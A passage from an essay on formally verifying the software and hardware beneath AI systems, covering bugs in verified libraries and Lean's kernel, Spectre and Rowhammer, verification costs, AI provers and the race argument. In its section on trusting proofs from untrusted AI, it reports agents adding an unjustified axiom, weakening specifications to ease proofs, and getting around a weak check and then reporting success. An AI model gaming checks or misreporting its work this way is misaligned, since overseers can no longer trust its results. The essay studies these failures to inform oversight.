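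Bhargavan's company, Cryspen, also develops a newer library called libcrux. In February 2026 he wrote that nobody had yet found a bug in its verified code. Symbolic Software (2026), cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi's firm, replied with three bugs, two in the mathematical specification of an encryption method and one in a correctness proof that Cryspen's documentation described as complete.

By June, *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) had listed 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library. Nine were in unverified code, including one that caused real decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. Four were in verified specifications and proofs. One of these was a wrong specification of multiplication, which undermined other proofs that had taken it as an axiom. Kobeissi and Bhargavan both have a professional interest in the dispute, but both say that most bugs were outside the proofs.

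The verified part held up better in a test of lean-zip, a file-compression program that ten AI agents had written and proved correct in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes the test, in which a Claude agent attacked the code in April 2026. The theorems and documentation had been removed so that the code's origin would not discourage the agent. In about 19 hours and 105 million trial runs, it found no memory errors in the verified code.

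It did find two bugs elsewhere. The unverified part that reads archive files didn't check the size stated in a file, so a 156-byte file with a stated size of several exabytes could crash the program. The other bug was in Lean's runtime, which requested n + 24 bytes of memory to store n bytes. If n was 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest possible value, the sum wrapped round to 23. The program then received only 23 bytes and could write far past the end.

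One of lean-zip's main theorems is that decompressing a compressed file of less than a gigabyte gives back the original. A program that never compressed anything would also satisfy this theorem, so the other theorems about the compression format matter too.

Lean also had bugs in its kernel, the part that checks proofs. In July 2026, Patrick Hulin used GPT-5.6 Sol to find a way to make the kernel accept a false theorem, according to Lean's release notes (2026). Three days after that bug was fixed, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem, that exploited a different kernel error. skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes the developers' account, in which the fix came one hour after the bug report.

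An independent checker called nanoda did not have the same bug, but it had one of its own. Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both bugs, according to another set of notes from Lean (2026). Two checkers are unlikely to accept the same bad proof by accident, but someone who knows both checkers can write a bad proof that both will accept.

In September, the developers fixed three more ways to prove a false theorem. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had found them with internal models, according to Lean (2026). In one case, Nanoda also accepted the false proof. Another of the three overflowed a 32-bit counter in the runtime, which required at least 18 gigabytes of free memory.

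The same month, the security firm Trail of Bits described a mismatch between Lean's logic and its compiled code in *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026). A function that extracts part of a text was supposed to return an empty text when given an enormous position, but the compiled version returned the whole text. Lean could therefore prove that the same text was both empty and not empty, and from that contradiction it could prove any statement. The trick works only if a proof relies on the compiler, and Lean's list of the axioms behind a theorem shows whether it does.

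That makes six ways to prove a false theorem in under three months, compared with the one critical bug a year that Monniaux and Boulmé reported for Coq. People now have much better tools for finding such bugs, so the higher rate doesn't necessarily mean that Lean is worse than Coq. The three bugs that Selsam found require a deliberately constructed input, so an honest user is unlikely to trigger one. But many AI safety plans involve accepting proofs from an untrusted AI, and deliberately constructed proofs are the main concern for those plans.

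### Spectre and Rowhammer

A kernel proof describes the processor by what its instructions do to registers and memory. Real processors also guess. When an instruction has to wait for data, the processor often predicts the result, carries on, and undoes its work if the prediction was wrong. Spectre uses this to steal data:

1. An attacker asks the kernel for an item far beyond the end of a list. The kernel correctly compares the position with the list's length before reading it.
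2. The length is slow to arrive from memory. The processor guesses that the position is valid and reads whatever is there, say a secret byte with the value 65.
3. Still guessing, it uses this byte to look up entry 65 of another table. This brings the entry into the cache, a small, fast memory.
4. The length arrives. The processor discards its results, but leaves entry 65 in the cache.
5. The attacker times how long it takes to read each entry of the table. Entry 65 is fastest, so the secret is 65.

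The registers and memory end up exactly as the kernel's specification requires, so a proof of correctness is still true, but the secrecy that people inferred from it fails. The seL4 developers had proved that their kernel could keep compartments from leaking information to one another, but their model contained no caches or clocks. In *Re: 432 Linux kernel CVEs*, a message to a security mailing list, Coopersmith (2026) cites this difference between real processors and people's models of them as a reason not to rely on a proven kernel.

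Rowhammer breaks the assumption that reading memory leaves its contents unchanged. Memory chips store bits as electric charges in rows. If a program reads one row many thousands of times in quick succession, charge can leak from the neighbouring rows and flip their bits. In 2014, Yoongu Kim and colleagues caused such flips in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested. The following year, researchers at Google used the effect to take over a Linux machine.

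A kernel proof assumes that memory changes only when something writes to it. Suppose the kernel's tables allow a program to use block 5 of memory, which is 0101 in binary. If an attacker flips the first bit by repeatedly accessing nearby memory, the entry becomes 1101, or block 13. If block 13 contains the tables themselves, the program can now give itself permission to use all of memory, even though the kernel executed every instruction correctly. The low rate of natural errors, such as those caused by cosmic rays, is little reassurance because an attacker can keep trying until a useful bit flips.

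The seL4 team has since made progress on timing leaks with *time protection*. The kernel gives each compartment its own share of the large caches, wipes the small ones whenever it switches compartments, and makes every switch take equally long. For example, if wiping takes between 20 and 50 microseconds depending on what the last program did, the kernel always waits until 60 have passed, so the delay doesn't reveal what the last program did.

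In 2023, Robert Sison and colleagues published a machine-checked proof that these measures prevent such leaks between compartments in a model of an operating system. The proof assumes that the processor can reset everything that affects timing. Many commercial processors can't, though researchers have added an instruction for this to an open-source processor design. The proof doesn't cover Rowhammer, or Spectre attacks within a single compartment.

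Cryptographers instead write code whose running time doesn't depend on any secret. A compiler can undo this by adding a shortcut. Other researchers have proved that a modified version of CompCert avoids the problem, but Bhargavan makes no such claim for libcrux compiled with an ordinary compiler.

### Where the failures were

The table lists the number of failures in each study. A dash means the study didn't cover that part or reported no number for it. The CompCert figures include only wrong-code bugs.

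| System | Proved part | Specification or model | Unverified code | Proof tools | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert, 2011 | 0 | 2 | 6 | – | – |
| IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, 2017 | 0 | 2 | 11 | 3 | – |
| HACL*, 2017–2026 | 0 | 2 | Several | – | – |
| libcrux and hpke-rs, 2026 | 1 | 3 | 9 | – | – |
| lean-zip, 2026 | 0 | 0 | 2 | – | – |
| Lean, July to September 2026 | – | – | – | 6 | – |
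| Spectre, Meltdown and Rowhammer | – | – | – | – | 3 |

Only one failure, the false proof in libcrux, was in the proved part. The most common failures were in unverified code, and extending the proofs could prevent them, which supports verifying more of the substrate. Such proofs would do much less to prevent the other failures, and hardware attacks can defeat a system even if its software is perfect.

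### From proof to probability

A developer who has to decide whether to run an AI needs to know how likely the whole system is to fail. Rushby builds on an idea of the reliability researcher Bev Littlewood, who proposed estimating the probability that a program is *perfect*, meaning that it will never fail however long it runs. A perfect program can't fail, so:

P(failure) = P(imperfect) × P(failure if imperfect)

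Suppose there is a 1% chance that the chemical plant's checking layer is imperfect, and that an imperfect one would fail once in 10,000 requests. The chance of failure on any one request is then 0.01 × 0.0001, or one in a million.

The total risk never exceeds 1%, however many requests follow. Yudkowsky preferred this kind of single, shared risk to a billion separate ones.

An attacker raises the second factor, P(failure if imperfect). If an AI can find any flaw, it can make an imperfect layer fail whenever it tries, so this probability is close to 1. Protection then depends entirely on keeping the first factor, P(imperfect), low.

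One way to estimate that factor is to consider all the programs that similar teams might have written for the same task with the same methods, and estimate the share that would have a flaw. But to be 95% confident that the share is below one in 10,000, someone would need about 30,000 such programs with no flaws, far more than anyone has verified.

The number therefore has to come from expert judgment. For a small safety monitor, Rushby thinks an assessor could plausibly put the chance of an error in the formal statements at about one in 10,000. He suggests a similar figure for gaps in the proof and one in 100,000 for a faulty prover. These add up to about 2.1 in 10,000, roughly twice his target of one in 10,000. He leaves out the risk of wrong requirements, which he considers a matter for the whole system.

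These figures look optimistic for anything larger than a small monitor. All three distributed systems had bugs, as did both cryptographic libraries. The prover's figure also makes sense only if its users are honest, because Selsam's models found three ways to fool Lean.

### Errors in published mathematics

If proofs are often wrong, the first factor could be much larger. Hardly anyone has measured how often they are, so *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* collects anecdotes. Ralph Boas, who edited a journal that reviews mathematical papers, reportedly said that most new results were true but that perhaps half the proofs were plainly wrong. Another mathematician guessed that only 1% of papers were so flawed. An editor who spent three years correcting David Hilbert's collected papers could repair every one except a claimed proof of the continuum hypothesis.

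Theorems tend to be true even when their proofs are faulty, apparently because mathematicians have a good sense of what is true. Programmers' intuitions about their code are less reliable. The seL4 code contained 144 undiscovered defects when it seemed to work, and TimSort's designers were wrong about its invariant. A faulty proof about a program is therefore more likely to hide a real defect.

The usual reply is that a proof assistant will reject a wrong proof. *Automation and Validation* (2025) says this about proofs written by AI. It is a good answer to the kind of error Boas described, where a step doesn't follow from the one before. It doesn't help when the theorem itself states the wrong thing, though machines can help find such mistakes too. Rushby mentions a group of formal specifications written without machine checking. When researchers analysed them with software, they found flaws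 in most of them.

### Can anyone verify a physical machine?

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that people could never trust program proofs the way they trust mathematical proofs. In their view, a theorem becomes believable only after mathematicians have read its proof, explained it to one another, simplified it and used the result elsewhere, which exposes errors. They thought nobody would do this for a program proof, which is long, dull and about one piece of software. They also expected specifications of real systems to be as long and complicated as the programs, and both to keep changing.

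"Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" (1979) underestimated machine checking. CompCert's proof is far too long for people to check through discussion, yet it removed the type of bug that Csmith found in every other compiler it tested. A 2019 post on co-author Richard Lipton's blog, "a clever way to find compiler bugs", relayed that result. But the paper was right that people have to examine the specifications. Errors in libcrux's specifications passed every automatic check, and an outsider found them by auditing the code.

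The philosopher James Fetzer made a more basic objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). He distinguished between a program as an abstract algorithm and a program as something that makes a physical machine act. People can prove theorems about the algorithm, because the rules of an abstract machine are true by definition. Only observation can show whether a particular chip follows those rules, and it can never do so with certainty. He concluded that verification can't guarantee how a real machine will perform.

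Ten computer scientists jointly rebuked the journal for publishing Fetzer's article. Rushby writes that most people in the field were unmoved because they already knew about the hazards Fetzer described, which are much like those on Rushby's own list. Rushby accounts for these hazards by raising his estimate of the probability of imperfection.

Fetzer's distinction is correct, and Spectre and Rowhammer illustrate it well, but it applies equally to every other way of gaining confidence in a machine. A test, too, shows only how one chip behaved on one occasion. A proof at least reduces what people have to learn by observation, from everything the software might do to a list of assumptions about the hardware.

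AI has made the concern of De Millo, Lipton and Perlis more pressing. According to Trail of Bits, Anthropic's machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines long. Hardly anyone will read that much, but mathematicians can still read the theorem's statement and the list of axioms, and run the proof through a second checker.

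## What verification costs and whether AI provers lower it

Until recently, people wrote machine-checked proofs mostly by hand. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) attributes the continued rarity of verified software more to this labour than to any limit of the theory. This labour matters because a verified substrate can't protect anyone if nobody can afford to build it.

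### What seL4 and CompCert cost

*Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that seL4 has 8,700 lines of C and about 200,000 lines of proof, and that the original proof took about 20 person-years. Line counts depend on what people include, and *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives about 10,000 lines of C and more than 100,000 lines of proof, with the same 20 person-years of effort.

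CompCert took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Rocq (the new name of Coq), according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). Its main developer, Xavier Leroy, counts about 14% of those lines as the compiler itself and 76% as the proof.

| | seL4 | CompCert |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 8,700 | about 5,900 |
| Lines of proof | about 200,000 | about 32,000 |
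| Lines of proof per line of code | 23 | 5.4 |
| Person-years | 20 | 3 |
| Lines of code per person-year | 435 | about 2,000 |

CompCert seems to have taken less effort to verify than seL4, partly because Leroy wrote the compiler in the proof assistant's own language, which is more compact than C and easier to reason about. Most of an AI stack is written in languages like C++ and Python, so seL4 is probably the better basis for estimating the effort of verifying one.

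### The same rate for an AI stack

Outsiders can't count the lines of code in a complete AI stack, because Nvidia keeps much of its GPU software closed. The figures below are round guesses for one server and exclude the many Linux drivers for devices it doesn't have. The total could easily be wrong by a factor of three.

| Layer | Guessed lines of code |
|---|---|
| Operating-system kernel and ordinary drivers | 3 million |
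| GPU driver and GPU libraries | 6 million |
| Tensor compiler and the compilers it relies on | 6 million |
| Training framework, language runtime and other libraries | 5 million |
| Total | 20 million |

At seL4's rate of 435 lines per person-year, verifying 20 million lines would take about 46,000 person-years and produce 460 million lines of proof. A thousand specialists would need 46 years, or ten at CompCert's rate. If a specialist costs $200,000 a year, verification at seL4's rate would cost about $460 per line of code, or $9.2 billion for the stack.

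Qualified specialists would be harder to find than money. Miyazono (2025), in *Set Laws AI Must Prove It's Following*, cites their scarcity as a reason verification hasn't spread, and hopes AI will make up for the shortage.

The figure for verification by hand would probably be even higher, because the seL4 developers designed their kernel to be easier to verify. The verified version runs on one processor core and excludes devices that write directly to memory, whereas a GPU driver constantly deals with such devices.

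### What happens when the code changes

A proof covers one version of a program, and AI companies change their software every day. Klein and colleagues reported that one fundamental change to seL4 affected less than 5% of the code, but updating the proof took about 17% of the original proof effort. A company that made such a change every month would need about twice the original effort every year. This is close to a worst case, since local changes to seL4 took much less effort, but it shows why verified programs tend to change rarely.

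Proofs can also stop working when the code stays the same. In *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI*, Ochem (2026) describes code for copying memory that he had proved correct seven years earlier. The newest version of the prover searched differently and so could not find the proof. He expected the repair to take several days, kept putting it off, and finally gave it to an AI agent. Ochem works for AdaCore, which sells verification tools, so he has an interest in the result.

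The best measurements come from Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) at MIT, who used Claude agents to verify xv6, a small Unix-like teaching kernel, in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*. Their theorem is about the exact machine code, so almost any change to the source moves addresses and breaks proofs throughout the kernel. They moved to a new version of the source 26 times. The median update changed 2,822 lines of specification and proof, about 0.2% of what the agents had written, and took 35 minutes of agent time and two prompts from a person. One update took 12.2 hours because the code had a new check that required a change to the specification.

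In total, the measurable updates used 1.8% of the project's agent time. So agents may solve most of the maintenance problem for changes that don't alter a program's purpose, though someone still has to decide what the new code should do when the purpose changes. These figures are for a kernel of 6,657 lines, and a change to a large training framework could affect far more proofs.

### Whether bugs are worth removing

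The short essay *Why software has bugs* argues that people could write correct software but usually choose not to, because removing every bug costs more than it's worth for the vast majority of applications. Where correctness matters more, companies pay for it. The essay's main example is the processor, which has around a billion transistors and is usually free of bugs because chip makers spend heavily on formal verification. The essay predicts that software will become correct in the same way once people depend on it enough.

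The essay overstates how much formal methods contribute to working chips, since chip makers check most of a design by simulation, as Hollander pointed out. But its economic argument doesn't depend on that claim and explains the AI stack well. A company that trains language models can tolerate a compiler that occasionally drops the best word, because users will mostly accept a slightly worse answer.

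The argument works best when the buyers of software also suffer from its bugs. If a fault in an AI's substrate hurts people who never bought the product, the company may rationally spend too little on preventing it. Greater dependence on AI wouldn't fix this by itself, because someone would still have to make the company pay for the harm or require the proof.

Most large systems have no formal specification, which is a second obstacle that money doesn't remove. For a driver or a training framework, the code is often the only complete description of the correct behaviour. Engineers would have to work out what each part is supposed to do before they could prove anything about it, and they might not agree about some parts.

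### How well AI provers do on tests

DafnyBench is one of the easier tests. It takes programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, removes the hints that lead the verifier to a proof, and has the AI put them back. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that the best result has risen from about 68% in the original study to about 89%. A widely quoted figure of 96% is the share of problems that at least one of several models solved.

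Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, set a harder task, in which the AI must write both the program and the proof from a formal specification. Ordinary language models succeeded on 82% of the problems in Dafny, 44% in Verus, a verifier for Rust, and 27% in Lean. Lean proofs usually have to spell out more steps than Dafny proofs, since Dafny's solver fills in many of them automatically.

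Scores have risen since then. In May, the company Logical Intelligence (2026) claimed 100% for its agent Aleph on Verina, a test of verified programming, and 94% on VeriSoftBench, a test of real-world software verification. The company said that Verina's creators had confirmed the first result. Harder problems remain. *ProofCoder* (2026), published in November, reports raising the success rate on software proofs from 47% to 60% at about half the previous cost.

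Results on seL4 are more relevant to the substrate. An earlier system proved 27% of 340 seL4 theorems. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model that proved 51.67% of 660 theorems, drawn from all ten categories of the seL4 proofs. A system by He and colleagues proved up to 77.6% of another set. It proposes one step at a time, uses the proof assistant Isabelle to reject steps that don't work, and searches for counterexamples to abandon hopeless attempts early. Experts who worked with it had 71.1% less proof-writing to do on average.

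These percentages overstate the provers' abilities because people had already written the specification, divided the kernel's correctness into thousands of theorems and proved many useful lemmas. A prover that can prove 78% of the theorems in such a structure might still be unable to design the structure. However, both teams used small models, and agents built on the strongest models have since done much larger jobs.

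### Programs verified mainly by AI

The xv6 proof is one of the most complete. Kaashoek and Zeldovich started with only an idea and finished in 102 days, including the time to build their own framework. Their main theorem describes what can appear on the screen. If someone types a command to print "hello world", the computer can print only that or one of a few listed error messages. To prove this, they had to cover the kernel, several programs that run on it, eight processor cores working at once, and power failures at any moment. The compiler isn't in the trusted base, because the theorem is about the machine code it produced.

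The proof has about 1.6 million lines, or 240 for every line of xv6, which is ten times seL4's ratio. Part of the difference comes from extra detail about the hardware. The agents also wrote long, specialized proofs that a human expert would have found too tedious to write. The subscriptions cost less than $3,000, or about 45 cents per line of xv6, not counting the authors' time or the cloud computers.

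ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's agents took four weeks to prove the main security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal's encryption. The proof is about 6.5 million lines of Lean. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, 1.2 million of those lines concern the reasoning behind the protocol and 5.3 million connect it to individual machine instructions. So more than 80% of the proof is about connecting the design to the running code.

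The theorem covers one library compiled for one type of processor, and Libnanews' *Signal* notes that the theorem assumes the low-level cryptographic routines are correct. DeepMind hasn't disclosed what the work cost, and it was able to build on earlier verification by Signal's own developers, as Xataka's *Verificar el código de Signal era un reto* reports.

*Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) estimates an average cost of "a few dollars per line" of Rust for verifying new code for SymCrypt, the cryptographic library in Windows. Agents wrote about 125,000 lines of proof. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), in which agents wrote and verified security software in Ada/SPARK, estimates that the cost fell by a factor of roughly 20 to 40. Lean (2026) quotes Son Ho, who works on SymCrypt at Microsoft, as saying, "We are verifying code faster than we can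 write it."

Agents are also good at translating finished proofs from one proof assistant to another. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes a port of the verified C compiler from Rocq to Lean in six weeks. In *lf-lean*, Theorem Labs claims that translating the 1,276 statements of a textbook took about two person-days instead of an estimated 2.75 person-years. Translation is easier than verifying something new because the existing proof serves as a guide.

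### The estimate again, with AI

At $5 a line, proofs for 20 million lines of code would cost about $100 million, compared with $9.2 billion by hand. But the $5 figure comes from cryptographic code, which has published standards to work from, and a GPU driver has no comparable standard.

Human labor may limit progress more than the price of the AI. If Kaashoek and Zeldovich both worked on the xv6 proof on all 102 days, they spent 204 person-days, or a little less than a working year. At that pace, 20 million lines would take about 2,800 person-years. This is a sixteenth of the estimate based on seL4, but still far too much for one company to complete before its next model. Kaashoek and Zeldovich are also among the most experienced people in the field.

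Even checking a finished proof takes time. The xv6 proof takes 81 minutes to check on a 24-core machine. At that rate, the proof for a stack 3,000 times as large would take that machine about 170 days, though the work could be split across many machines.

### The part that stays slow

Kaashoek and Zeldovich typed 6,058 prompts, half of them 13 words or fewer. Many told an agent to finish a particular proof. The researchers' main work was deciding what to prove. Several times an agent spent days adding lemmas without making progress because Kaashoek and Zeldovich hadn't yet understood the problem. They discarded the work and started again with a more exact goal, and in three cases they needed three attempts.

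Changing existing specifications took the longest. When a kernel function's specification was too weak for a proof about a program that used it, the authors had to strengthen it, repair everything that relied on it and try again. Each attempt took about an hour and often revealed another weakness.

A researcher at the verification company Galois found that Claude could complete many difficult proof steps but still needed a human "project manager" (*Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*). *VeriBench* (2026), which tests both stating theorems and proving them, finds that stating them is at least as serious a bottleneck as proving them.

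Some layers of the substrate are easier to specify. A compiler only has to preserve a program's behaviour, so one specification covers every program it translates. Theorem Labs relied on the same idea when it translated the textbook. Proofs may therefore come to take little effort for compilers sooner than for drivers or training frameworks, whose purpose someone has to describe piece by piece.

### Trusting a proof from an AI that nobody trusts

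Two incidents from the xv6 project show what a proof checker can and can't do. In the first, an agent was trying to verify the code that allocates space for a new file and didn't notice that the code had a bug. It changed the code and added an axiom to get around the difficulty. The checker accepts axioms without proof, but it lists the ones behind the theorem, so anyone who reads the list will see one that shouldn't be there.

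In the second incident, the agents had proved that files survive a crash, but the theorem assumed that the computer restarted after every crash with a fresh copy of the original disk, so it didn't cover files that users had saved. The checker accepted the proof because it was valid. An agent had recorded the problem in a long design document, but the authors hadn't read that far and learned of it only when they asked whether all the work was finished.

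A small checker is a good defence against the first kind of mistake, an error in the proof, because it applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof. Running several checkers reduces the danger from bugs like Lean's. Anthropic says in *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* that Claude agents completed the Fermat proof in 11 days, and it lists two independent external checkers and three standard axioms for the proof.

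The second kind of mistake is in the statement of the theorem, which a checker cannot catch because it has nothing to compare the statement with. *The Prover Is the Judge* describes software that passed every proof but worked for only one of the intended settings, and an agent that got around a weak check and then reported success. In the xv6 project, agents sometimes weakened a specification to make its proof easier, until the authors put specifications and proofs in separate files and told the agents which files not to change.

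An AI that wrote both the specification and the program could do the same on purpose, by leaving a gap in the specification and exploiting it in the program. DeepMind had human experts review every specification in the Signal project. According to Xataka, DeepMind researcher Swarat Chaudhuri compared going without such review to letting AI sit exams it had set for itself.

People don't have to read every specification and proof. The main xv6 theorem depends on 4,627 lines of the project's own definitions, plus about 21,000 lines that describe the processor. The remaining specifications are intermediate steps in the proof, and if one of them is too weak, the final proof fails. In the Signal project, people have to trust about 26,000 lines, compared with 6.5 million lines of proof.

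Tests can help check the lines that people have to trust. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran 77 small test programs on an emulator and on real or simulated processors, and compared the results with their formal model. They found 35 differences. In one, the model's disk carried out requests in the order it received them, while the emulated disk sometimes changed the order. The proof would therefore have assumed an ordering that the emulated disk did not guarantee.

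Metz reports in *Cyber Defence* that several start-ups now want to verify the world's software with AI. He adds that designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once people start using an application. Making proofs easier to produce doesn't change that, but it lets people find out sooner that a specification is wrong. Kaashoek and Zeldovich often told an agent to attempt a proof they expected to fail, because the place where it got stuck showed them what they had missed.

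### The race

Verification also takes time, and a rival may build a powerful AI first. Shane Legg raised this objection in 2008, in the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. He expected Friendliness to take longer to solve than the first powerful AI would take to build. He argued that Yudkowsky's group would probably not be first, because it was small and had chosen a harder problem than its rivals while allowing itself fewer methods, and so its work would probably not affect the future. Legg's own aim was to "maximise the safety of the first powerful AGI", even if that only reduced the chance of it killing everyone from almost certain to probable.

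Yudkowsky replied that being short of time doesn't make the problem easier. He compared it to a blank wall that a team either climbs or doesn't, with no credit for getting higher than its rivals. Another commenter said that arriving first helps only if a team has a plan that leads somewhere good, but would have accepted a plan with a known 1% chance of success if disaster was otherwise 99.9% likely.

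Fox and Sotala repeated the objection in 2013. They thought a team free to use rough methods would have a decisive lead over one working from pure theory. People at the Singularity Institute had told them that safety research would settle so many basic design questions that the institute's own project would be faster, but Fox and Sotala doubted it. They wanted the institute to develop safety measures that other teams could add to the imperfect systems they were going to build anyway. Yudkowsky answered that his group didn't think it had time to waste on perfection, and that it insisted on strict methods because he knew of no others that could work.

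A small calculation shows where they disagree. Let f be the chance that a careful team finishes first, s the chance that its AI is safe, and r the chance that a rival's AI is safe. If only the first AI matters, the chance of a good outcome is f·s + (1 − f)·r. The numbers below are invented, with r at 5%.

| The team's choice | f | s | Good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip the proofs, if Legg is right | 50% | 20% | 12.5% |
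| Skip the proofs, if Yudkowsky is right | 50% | 0% | 2.5% |
| Do slow, expensive proofs | 10% | 60% | 10.5% |
| Do fast, cheap proofs | 40% | 60% | 27% |

If proofs are slow, the best choice depends on whether an unproven AI has any real chance of being safe, but if they are fast, the team should do them either way. So AI provers weaken Legg's objection a good deal, as long as writing the specifications doesn't use up the time they save. They help less if a proof about the substrate adds little to s, which is likely when most of the danger comes from the AI's goals.

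The race argument is also weaker for the substrate than for the AI itself. A verified kernel or compiler works for anyone's AI and reveals nothing about how to build one. Its developers can publish it, as seL4's did, and a rival who finishes first may already be using it. Publishing would raise r, and it fits Legg's aim and Fox and Sotala's advice better than it fits a plan to win the race.

### Verifying only the critical part

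A team that can't wait for the whole stack can verify the part where a fault would do the most damage. Microsoft has done this with SymCrypt, whose algorithms protect Windows and the Azure cloud service. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes writing new cryptographic code in a safe form of Rust and proving it correct, while the rest of Windows stays as it is.

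For an AI, the critical part might be a checking layer of 500 lines and a kernel of 10,000, together about 0.05% of the guessed 20 million lines. Verifying this part would take 24 person-years at seL4's rate, or cost about $50,000 at $5 a line. Cost is therefore a weak objection to verifying only the critical part, though it is a very strong objection to verifying everything.

The xv6 theorem includes a working example in which a user can run any unverified program in a sandbox. Under the theorem, the program can print anything on the screen until the computer restarts, but it can't damage the kernel or change any file except one it was given access to when it started.

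The theorem doesn't guarantee that an AI agent in such a sandbox can't obtain other programs' secrets, or that those programs will ever get to run. A GPU that can write directly to memory would need its own proof or a separate computer. Engineers would still have to test the millions of lines of code inside the boundary, where a mistake like the reversed sign at OpenAI could change what the AI is trying to do.
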